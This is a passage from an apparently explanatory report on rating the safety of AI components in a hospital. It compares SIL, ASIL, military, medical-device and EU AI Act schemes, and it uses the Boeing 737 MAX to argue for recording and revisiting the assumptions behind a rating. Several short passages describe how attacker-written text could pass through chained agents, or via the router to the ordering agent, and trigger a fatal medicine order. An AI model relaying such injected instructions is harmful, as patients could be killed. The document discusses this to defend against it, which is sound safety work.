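The error rate soon levels off if each agent catches half the mistakes it receives, but keeps rising if the agents catch hardly any. Testing each agent alone would not distinguish these cases, because every agent would show a 2% error rate in both.

The hospital can estimate k with the planted-error method it uses for clinicians. In a copy of the system that can't reach real patients, a tester changes one agent's output, such as a patient's weight, and counts how often the error reaches the final order. If 90 of 100 planted errors do, the later agents catch very few of them. The tester should also count how many actions each error affects, because a supervisor that gives the same wrong figure to ten agents could cause ten wrong orders.

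The result would not cover attacks, because an attacker can write text that gets each agent to pass it on. For that text, k could be close to 100% even if the agents catch most honest mistakes. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text, which limits what an attacker can pass along. Structured data would not stop a wrong weight, because a wrong number can still fit the required format.

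### The objection that everything gets a high rating

One objection to rating parts by the actions they can reach is that in many agents, nearly every part can influence every action. A part that detects the language of a message would be rated Catastrophic because the planner reads its output and can order medicines. If all twelve parts of an agent get the top rating, the ratings don't help anyone decide where to spend money, and developers may start to ignore them. The industry makes a similar complaint about the EU's rule on combined systems.

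The objection describes a real drawback, but the high ratings are accurate for an agent whose parts share one powerful account and exchange free text. A manipulated language detector in such an agent might be able to trigger a fatal order. The parts all get the same rating because the hospital hasn't put any limits between them.

Enforced permissions can restore the distinctions. Suppose the hospital divides its twelve-part agent into three agents of four parts each, for leaflets, blood tests and medicines. Each agent has its own account, and no text passes between them. Four parts are now rated Negligible, four Marginal and only four Catastrophic. IMDA similarly recommends that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, be set up as several agents with narrow roles rather than a single "all-powerful" one.

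The division works only if the patient chooses the agent from a menu. If a language model chose instead, it could send any message to the medicines agent, so it would count as a thirteenth part and be rated Catastrophic.

Severity alone gives very different parts the same rating. The medicines agent's language detector and its tool caller are both Catastrophic, although a mistake by the detector has to get past several other parts before it harms anyone. For accidental mistakes, an assessor can reflect this difference by giving the two parts different software control categories, provided the parts in between offer planned and independent protection. The difference is much smaller for attacks, because an attacker can write one message to get past all the parts.

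Some useful agents can't be divided this way. Meta concedes that some tasks, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, don't easily fit its rule. A hospital that wants an agent to read strangers' messages, open medical records and order any medicine overnight would have to give nearly every part the top rating. If it can't do the work that rating requires, it could let the agent prepare the orders overnight and have the ordering system hold them until a pharmacist arrives in the morning.

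## Rate one system under each scheme

The hospital's agent gets a high rating because of the worst action it can take, while its ranker can get a lower one because of the safeguards behind it. To compare the schemes fairly, an assessor has to apply them all to the same arrangement. Suppose the hospital runs its four components like this:

- The **router** picks one of four queues. A nurse looks through the three non-urgent queues for emergencies and catches 80% of them in time. The agent answers some of the messages in the prescriptions queue.
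- The **ranker** orders an urgent queue that takes nine hours to clear. A nurse checks the bottom every half hour, and a separate program flags urgent symptoms.
- The **calculator** suggests doses to clinicians. A pharmacist recalculates each dose from a second record of the patient's weight, and separate software enforces a limit for the patient's age.
- The **agent** can order any medicine. Its orders go straight to the pharmacy, and nobody checks them.

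### The router in numbers

The figures in this example are invented and describe a smaller hospital than in the earlier examples. It receives 200 messages a day, of which 1% are emergencies, and it tolerates one case of serious harm from misrouting in 100 years. The right-hand column shows the same hospital without the nurse's check and with a worse router.

| Per year | 2% misrouted, nurse catches 80% | 5% misrouted, no nurse |
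|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 730 | 730 |
| Emergencies misrouted | 14.6 | 36.5 |
| Emergencies still in the wrong queue after any check | 2.9 | 36.5 |
| Cases of serious harm, if 5% of those end badly | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Tolerable cases | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Further risk reduction needed | 15 times | 183 times |
| SIL on the low-demand scale | 1 | 2 |

The result moves to SIL 2 only with both changes. The hospital would need a 73-fold reduction with the better router but no nurse, and a 37-fold reduction with the nurse but the worse router. Both are within the SIL 1 band of 10 to 100. Lowering the tolerable rate to one case in 1,000 years would also move the first column to SIL 2.

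The SIL applies to whatever the hospital adds to provide the missing risk reduction, such as a program that scans every queue for urgent symptoms and pages a doctor, and not to the router. Ladkin (2025) explains in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* that software essential to a SIL 1 function gets a "systematic capability" of 1.

The last row of the table also has a problem. The low-demand scale is for functions needed at most once a year, but this scanner would be needed about 3 times a year in the first case and 37 times in the second.

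King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, shows how the wrong scale can mislead. Suppose a protective device breaks once in 25 years on average, staff test it once a year, and the plant needs it 100 times a year. At any moment there is a 2% chance that it is broken, so the low-demand formula predicts two accidents a year. That is impossible at this failure rate if someone repairs the device after an accident. In a real oil and gas project, where operators expected to need a pressure safeguard 22 times a year, the low-demand calculation gave a requirement of SIL 2, while the correct calculation gave SIL 1.

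On the high-demand scale, the hospital starts from the harm it can tolerate and works back to the scanner:

tolerable failures = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 a year ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

SIL 1 covers rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ an hour, so this target is slightly too lenient for any SIL. Both columns have the same result because the calculation no longer includes the number of misrouted emergencies.

That makes sense for a scanner that crashes and stays down until somebody notices, but less sense for one that keeps running and doesn't recognise a vaguely worded emergency, since every new message is another chance to miss one. To let through only 0.2 emergencies a year, such a scanner can miss at most 1 in 15 of those it receives in the first case and 1 in 183 in the second. The hospital would do better to make that miss rate the requirement, whatever SIL it assigns. To show with 95% confidence that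 the scanner meets it, the hospital would need about 43 independent test emergencies without a miss in the first case and about 545 in the second.

### The ratings side by side

Several of these schemes have no legal force in a hospital, and the table uses them only by analogy. The ratings are judgements, and all four components could contribute to a death.

| Scheme | Status in this hospital | Router | Ranker | Calculator | Agent |
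|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military control category and index | Analogy; written for US defence systems | 2, index 1 | 3, index 2 | 3, index 2 | 1, index 1 |
| SIL | Analogy; written for electronic safety functions | None | None | None | None |
| ASIL | Analogy; covers only road vehicles | D | C | C | D |
| TR 5469 usage level | Analogy; advice on AI near safety functions | None | C | C | None |
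| Aviation level | Analogy; covers only aviation | 3A | 1B | 1B | 3B |
| IMDRF category | International guidance | III | III | III | IV |
| EU device class | Law, if sold in the EU as a medical device | IIb | IIb | IIb | III |
| IEC 62304 software class | Standard for medical software | C | C, or A if the safeguards make the risk acceptable | C, or A if the safeguards make the risk acceptable | C |
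| EU AI Act | Law in the EU, but these duties do not apply yet | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk, if it counts as AI | High-risk |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Voluntary advice for agents | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Worst reachable action | Method for parts of agents | Catastrophic | None | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The ASIL row requires the most interpretation. Death is possible, so the severity is S3 throughout. Exposure could mean the share of days with an emergency, which is most days (E4), or the share of messages that are emergencies, which is only 1%. The table uses E4. The nurse misses one emergency in five, so the router's errors are hardly "normally controllable", and the router gets C3 and ASIL D. The extra checks on the ranker and calculator arguably justify C2 and ASIL C. If the hospital chose E3 instead, all four ratings would drop by one level.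 The standard was written for cars and doesn't specify which choice is right here.

The EU device classes follow the Medical Device Coordination Group's table. Read literally, Rule 11 would put all four components in class III, because each informs decisions that could lead to a death.

Some schemes are missing because they do not produce a tier for a component. OWASP's AIVSS needs a specific vulnerability to score, and Singapore's framework has no formula. EU privacy law and the US state laws determine only whether a tool is covered.

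Every scheme that rates the agent rates it highest of the four, or tied for highest. The hospital should therefore limit the agent's permissions first, whichever scheme is best.

### Why the ratings differ

**Severity** barely distinguishes the four components, because a mistake by any of them could kill someone. A scheme can separate them only if it also includes another factor.

The military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, also rates a component's **control**. It gives the router a stricter index than the ranker because the router has only one imperfect check behind it, a nurse who catches 80% of the errors. This fits a note to category 2, which describes other mechanisms that "can partially mitigate" a hazard. The ranker's two safeguards could justify category 3 if they are as independent as the hospital assumes.

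The SIL calculation adds **probability**, which explains the widest gap in the example. The router has the strictest military index, but the scanner behind it needs at most SIL 1 in the first case. The military index does not depend on how many emergencies arrive or how often a delay causes harm. If the hospital grew to ten times its size with the same error rates and tolerable rate, the required risk reduction would rise from a factor of 15 to a factor of 146, while the router's other ratings would stay the same.

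The EU laws start from the product's purpose. If the hospital removed every safeguard from the ranker, its military index would rise to 1, but it would still be class IIb and high-risk. Conversely, if a vendor described the router as a tool that sorts messages by topic, with no medical purpose, the router might fall outside both the device rules and the AI Act's product route, although it could still send a message about chest pain to billing.

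But the AI Act also lists emergency triage among its sensitive uses. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft guidelines expressly treat a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. They exclude tools that manage appointments. The hospital's router falls between the two. If it counts as emergency triage, it is high-risk even if it is not a medical device, and its provider's duties begin in December 2027 instead of August 2028.

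The agent schemes are based on what an attacker could do. The calculator satisfies the Rule of Two because it doesn't read strangers' messages, but an accidental error about a patient's weight could still be fatal. The router also satisfies the rule, but its worst reachable action is Catastrophic because it can pass a malicious message to the agent.

The ranker's "None" in the last row is misleading. The ranker can't trigger any action by software, but its worst error makes the nurses fail to act. An assessor who rates such a component by its reachable actions should add "leave an emergency unread" to the list, which would make the ranker Catastrophic as well.

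The usage levels have a similar gap. The ranker and calculator get level C because each has separate software behind it that might count as a safety function. The router and the agent have no such software, so they get no level, although they are the two least protected components. "None" in the table means only that there is nothing for the scheme to rate.

### The schemes compared on five points

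| Scheme | What it rates | Can a lesser role lower the tier? | Credit for safeguards | Harms it counts | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military index | A software function | Yes, through the control category | Planned, independent safeguards can improve the category | Injury, environmental damage, financial loss | Set analyses and tests |
| SIL | A safety function | No, but many components need no SIL | Other protection lowers the reduction still needed | Injury and damage to health | Hardware failure rates and methods for developing software |
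| ASIL | A hazard, then the requirements that address it | Only if the part could not cause the harm | People's ability to avoid harm counts, and independent parts can share a requirement | Injury | Development methods, reviews and hardware targets |
| Usage level | How AI relates to a safety function | Yes | Complete separation earns level D | Injury and other harm covered by functional safety | Depends on the technology class, and is vague for class II |
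| EU device class | A product with a medical purpose | Yes, under the non-binding guidance | None | Harm to patients' health | From IIa up, assessment by a notified body |
| IEC 62304 class | Medical software or a part of it | Only if its failure would do less harm | Safeguards outside the software count | Injury and death | Design documents and tests |
| EU AI Act | An AI system and its intended purpose | Only if it takes the system out of the class | Human review earns none; the value of technical safeguards is unclear | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | The same set of duties for every high-risk system |
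| Reachable actions | A part of an agent | No, if its output can still trigger the action | Only a conventional gate removes an action | Whatever the assessor includes | Nothing until the hospital attaches work to it |

The safeguards column matters most in practice, because it shows what a developer gains by making the system safer. A second check on the ranker can reduce the work the military standard requires, but not the work the device rules require.

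Schemes that give credit for safeguards may value some more than others. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks them from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, changing the design, adding engineered devices, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard advises against relying on that last group alone for a hazard that could kill or cause serious injury. The nurse's check of the router's other queues is a procedure, so this ranking gives the hospital another reason to add the scanner.

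The column on harms matters most for components outside medicine and engineering. The Home Office's visa router gets no SIL or ASIL, but an AI version could be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because that law also protects fundamental rights.

### Why one tier cannot be converted into another

With a conversion table, a vendor could look up the SIL equivalent to its part's ASIL D rating and sell the part to a chemical plant without repeating the work.

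The hospital's ratings show why no such table can work in general. The router and the ranker are both in device class IIb, but the router has military index 1 and the ranker has index 2. A table that converted IIb into an index would get at least one of them wrong. Converting in the other direction fails too, because the router and the agent both have index 1 but are in classes IIb and III. Each scheme discards information that another scheme uses, and nobody can recover it from the tier alone.

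The term "safety function" may not mean the same thing under IEC 61508 and the AI Act. Under IEC 61508, a safety function protects against a specific hazardous event. The European Parliament and Council tie the term to the provider's intended purpose in the preamble to their 2026 amendments to the AI Act. A scanner sold only to help staff work faster would therefore perform no safety function in the legal sense, even if the hospital relied on it to find emergencies. It could still be a safety component under the failure test.

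Researchers have nevertheless published mappings. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) pairs ASIL A to D with SIL 1 to 4 in order, so that ASIL D equals SIL 4. The router's ASIL D rating was only an analogy, but this mapping would turn it into SIL 4, which means reducing risk by a factor of at least 10,000. By the hospital's own figures, the first case needs a factor of only 15, so the hospital would be paying for a safeguard nearly 700 times as dependable as it needs.

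Other mappings pair ASIL D with SIL 3. An ASIL D part has to detect or control 99% of hardware faults, which corresponds more closely to SIL 3, and ASIL D does not always require the redundancy that SIL 4 designs generally need. The reason for choosing SIL 4 is that ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, below 10⁻⁸ an hour, falls in the SIL 4 band. For reusing hardware, SIL 3 is the more cautious choice because it assumes a lower level of integrity. Engineers would still have to check the part against the rest of IEC 61508.

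*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the levels used in several industries by approximate failures per hour. The aviation levels run from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion, while the automotive levels begin at about one in a million. These rates are useful for comparing hardware targets but much less useful for a learned model, because developers usually can't show that the model meets them.

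*When automotive safety meets machinery safety* rejects a direct equivalence between automotive and machinery levels, warning that the two differ in how engineers derive them, in their hardware measures and in the validation expected. The rules for splitting a requirement also differ, so a part that reached ASIL B as half of a split ASIL D requirement has no obvious SIL.

However, Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues (2012), in *Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains*, brought together experts from the automotive, aviation, industrial automation, nuclear, railway and space industries. They found that the schemes were not fundamentally different and could be instances of a single consistent scheme, according to the review *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019). The review also describes another comparison, of software standards in six industries, which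 found significant differences in planning, test coverage and the independence of checks.

These findings are compatible because safety schemes share the idea that worse harm calls for more care but attach different work to each level. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) similarly concludes from earlier comparisons that the standards all use levels to allocate safety requirements, but define the levels and allocate the requirements differently. A common theory would help engineers understand an unfamiliar standard, but they could not use it to find out which tests a supplier had skipped.

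The shared idea also applies less well when an attacker is involved. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) explains that a safety engineer can use the severity of an accident to set its highest acceptable probability, then use that probability to decide how much care a part needs. A security engineer can't complete the same steps, because the probability of an attack also depends on the attacker's skill, motivation and equipment, which the developers don't control and which may change.

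They define a security level by how far a protective function has to reduce the likelihood of an attack. On their five-step likelihood scale, lowering an attack from "frequent" to "extremely remote" is three steps, which gives level B on a scale from E to A. They then tried to match these levels to the seven evaluation levels (EAL) of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of products:

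| Security level | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation level | EAL1 | EAL2 or EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL5 |

The mapping gives the two strictest security levels the same evaluation level. The researchers excluded EAL6 and EAL7 as unrealistic because evaluations that strict were rare, and they acknowledge the lost distinction as a drawback. The mapping also does not establish how the work done on a product relates to the protection it needs, since the result still depends on who attacks the product.

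The trust metrics survey goes further and places EAL5 in the same column as ASIL D and SIL 4. That seems unwise for the hospital's agent, because an EAL5 evaluation might show that its login system resists attack but would not show that the agent orders the right dose.

Engineers can reuse the evidence behind a tier much more safely than the tier itself. The nurse's measured catch rate, for example, can go into the SIL calculation, help justify a military control category and support the case for a lower IEC 62304 class. If a supplier offers the hospital a component "certified to SIL 3", the hospital should ask which safety function and hazard the claim covers, what the supplier assumed about the rest of the system, and what tests the supplier ran. The hospital can then use the test results where its own conditions match those of the tests, and rate the component again for its role in the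 hospital's system.

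## Record the rating and redo it when the role changes

The hospital's ranker has an index of 2 because a nurse checks the bottom of the queue, a second program looks for urgent symptoms, and the queue takes nine hours to clear. If any of these changes, the rating may be wrong, and the hospital is unlikely to notice unless somebody has written down what the rating depends on.

### What the record contains

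The record begins with the role statement, the version of the component, the worst harm it could contribute to, the rating, and the name of the person who accepted it. It then lists each assumption and safeguard behind the rating. For the ranker, with invented evidence, the list might look like this:

| Assumption or safeguard | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the urgent-queue nurses use the order | Access log for the ranker's output | Any other person or program starts using it |
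| The queue clears within nine hours | Three months of queue times | It takes longer on three days in a month |
| A nurse checks the bottom every half hour | Shift logs, with 98% of checks on time | On-time checks fall below 95%, or the hospital cuts the shift |
| A separate program flags urgent symptoms | It caught 90 of 100 emergencies that the ranker had put too low | Either program gets a new model |

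An assumption without evidence should earn no credit. The evidence has to name the version the hospital tested, and the record should keep results that count against the rating. Boeing's 737 MAX shows why these requirements matter, although it involved ordinary software, not AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

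MCAS was originally meant to act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

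Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains that Boeing chose this class because it assumed pilots would notice the movement, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

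Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could activate MCAS. A faulty sensor would also make the control column shake and trigger warnings about speed and altitude, so the test pilots had an easier problem than a real crew would. Because the class was only "major", Boeing's assessment did not require a second sensor.

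The House committee's timeline contains several events that should have reopened the rating:

| Date | Event | What it meant for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | Contradicts Boeing's assumption of a response within four seconds |
| 17 December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asks whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Identifies a cause that the simulator tests left out |
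| 30 March 2016, 8:00 am | Programme leaders approve the redesign | Changes the limit and the speed range |
| 30 March 2016, 11:16 am | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Makes it harder for pilots to recognise the fault |
| June 2016 | A test pilot finds MCAS working against his own adjustments, and engineers decide against a redesign to deal with faulty sensor readings | Shows that activations can repeat |

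The FAA official who agreed to change the manual did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One sensor had read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing all 157 on board.

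Repeated activations made the larger limit more dangerous. If pilots reversed only half of each full movement, three activations would leave the stabiliser 3.75 degrees out of position, compared with 0.9 degrees under the original limit.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed pilots would. The assumption had some basis, because one of those crews, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, faced the same fault, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. Three flights are too few to establish how often pilots would fail, but they show that Boeing could not rely on every crew to respond correctly.

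Boeing did revisit the rating after the redesign. Pilots evaluated MCAS again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" class. But an international review panel, quoted in the House report, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe MCAS's wider role. The US Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times.

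A single record of the 0.6-degree limit, the speed range and the four-second response would have shown on the morning of 30 March 2016 that the rating was out of date. A requirement to repeat the assessment would probably not have been enough, because Boeing did repeat it. Recording the evidence for each assumption would have mattered more, because it would have shown that no simulator test included the other warnings and that one test pilot had taken more than twice the assumed time to respond. Boeing cited that slow response in an internal document, which it updated six times between 2015 and 2018 but never gave to the FAA.

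The record would also have needed version numbers. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker MCAS, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Boeing had earlier put a different version in a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick, so any record of safe service on the tanker would have been evidence about a different role.

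People with no stake in the result should test the assumptions. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Following the existing procedure is not enough either. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, a later audit by the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS.

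### How roles change without a decision

Boeing's managers approved the change to MCAS at a meeting. An AI component's role can change without any meeting.

Users may stop checking a component's output. For example, the hospital's calculator merely influences a dose while clinicians still work it out themselves, but it determines the dose once they stop.

A score can also gain new uses. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery to help doctors plan the operation. Three other systems then use that score directly or indirectly. One suggests anaesthetic doses, one monitors ward patients for signs that they are getting worse, and one helps allocate beds. The ward monitor sets tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to spare nurses false alarms.

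If the vendor improves the risk score, the ward monitor may get worse. Suppose that 50 patients deteriorate in a year and the monitor misses 5% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk:

| | Labelled high-risk | Labelled low-risk | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 | 20 | 5.5 |
| After the update | 20 | 30 | 7.0 |

The update moved ten of these patients into the low-risk group. Their new scores may be fair estimates of their risk from surgery, but the monitor now misses about a quarter more deteriorations, even though nobody has changed it. The vendor of the risk score would not see this in its own tests.

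A supplier may replace the model inside a product, or a customer may change a setting. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This changes who gets an interview without altering the code or training data.

The role of a general assistant is especially likely to drift. Staff who use one to summarise CVs may begin asking it to compare the candidates. If the supplier then adds tools and planning, the assistant may take part in decisions without anyone having chosen to give it that role. In the hospital, a technician who lets the test-booking program cancel tests also gives that power to every agent that uses the program's account.

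### What a supplier can rate

A company that sells a general language model can't rate the hospital's router, because it doesn't know about the four queues or the nurse who checks them. The company can state what it has tested, how the model tends to fail, and what it assumes about the system around the model.

The car industry has a formal version of this arrangement. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part it designs before knowing which car will use it. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, including their ASIL, and builds the part to meet them. The carmaker later checks whether those assumptions hold in its car. If they don't, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

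The hospital could check a model vendor's assumptions in the same way:

| Vendor's assumption | The hospital's router | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A person sees each output before it takes effect | The router moves messages automatically | No |
| Ordinary code rejects any answer outside a fixed list | The code accepts only the four queue names | Yes |
| Users write in English | 6% of messages are in other languages | Not for those messages |

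The first row means the hospital can't rely on any vendor safety claim that assumes human review. For the third row, the hospital could test the model in the other languages or send those messages straight to a nurse.

The comparison with cars is limited because a supplier of brake sensors can guess fairly well what a brake needs, while a supplier of a general model may have customers in many trades and can offer only broad assumptions. If that supplier calls its model "low-risk", it is making a claim about systems it has never seen. The hospital therefore has to do more of the testing than a carmaker would.

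### Supplier and integrator duties under Article 25

The EU AI Act divides duties along similar lines. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
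- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr explains that a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose AI system is in the third group. The hospital would also be in this group if it built its router on a general-purpose AI system and the router was high-risk under Article 6.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council made this duty more specific in July 2026. Where relevant, the help now includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The hospital needs much the same things for the evidence column of its record.

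The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But a separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, but not suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that forbids such uses would still have to cooperate. A hospital should therefore settle this in the contract before it buys.

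The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before replacing a model. According to Schnurr, the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should tell each other about changes, and it does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider.

A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. This test is hard to apply. In one of Schnurr's examples, retraining a recruitment model on the last year's applications can change its accuracy for different groups, even though the retraining sounds routine. Providers also have some choice over how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broader one allows more changes later without a new assessment.

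A type of high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. On this wording, a ranker whose design stays the same would remain exempt even if nurses came to rely on it more.

### Changes planned in advance

Regulators don't want every improvement to require a new approval. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

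The maker of stroke triage software might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners. The protocol could allow a release only if the new version flags at least 95% of the strokes and at most 11% of the other scans in a fixed test set. The maker could not use the plan to start removing scans from the radiologist's list, because that would change the device's intended use.

The EU has a comparable rule for AI that keeps learning after its release. Changes that the provider set out in advance and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

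Such plans work well for changes to a model whose role stays the same, but they can't cover every downstream effect. In Schnurr's example, the update to the surgical risk score falls under an approved plan but could still disturb the ward monitor. The hospital should send notice of every planned change to those responsible for each component that uses the output.

### Triggers for a new rating

The hospital can detect most role changes from figures its software already collects. The thresholds here are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own.

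| Component | What to measure | When to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Override rate, the share of doses that clinicians change | It falls by a quarter from its level at the last rating |
| Agent | Share of its draft replies that staff send unchanged | It rises above 90% |
| Ranker | Time to clear the urgent queue | It exceeds nine hours on three days in a month |
| Agent | Permissions of every account it can use | Any addition |
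| All four | People and programs that use the output | Any addition |
| All four | Version of the model, instructions or tools | Any change outside an agreed plan |

If the override rate falls from 8% of doses one year to 4% the next, the calculator may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. Planting errors can show which happened, because clinicians who still check carefully will catch as many planted errors as before.

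The hospital also needs enough cases to tell a real fall in the override rate from chance variation. With 2,000 doses a month and an override rate of 8%, it should expect about 160 overrides, and the count will usually be between 136 and 184 if the rate hasn't changed. A fall to 120, the threshold in the table, would be strong evidence of a change. A ward with 50 doses a month should expect only four overrides and would see none in about one month in 65 by chance, so it should combine several months before drawing a conclusion.

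Comparisons should go back to the last rating, not to the previous month. If the override rate falls by a twentieth every month, the first drop is from 160 overrides to 152, too small to distinguish from chance. After a year the rate is down to 4.3%, just over half its original level. Schnurr raises the same problem with software updates that are each too small to count as substantial, and suggests regulators could require a periodic check of their combined effect.

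A monthly report is too slow for permissions, because an agent can use a new one immediately. The hospital's access system should block any new permission until the person responsible for the rating has approved it.

Schnurr warns that strict rules on modifications could discourage companies from improving their systems. The same could happen inside a hospital if every trigger led to months of paperwork. But the assessor only has to redo the parts of the rating that the change affects. EU product guidance likewise does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. If the ranker's queue grows from nine hours to eleven, the hospital has to reassess the nurse's checks and the delay at the bottom of the list, but it can keep its test results for the symptom scanner if the messages haven't changed.
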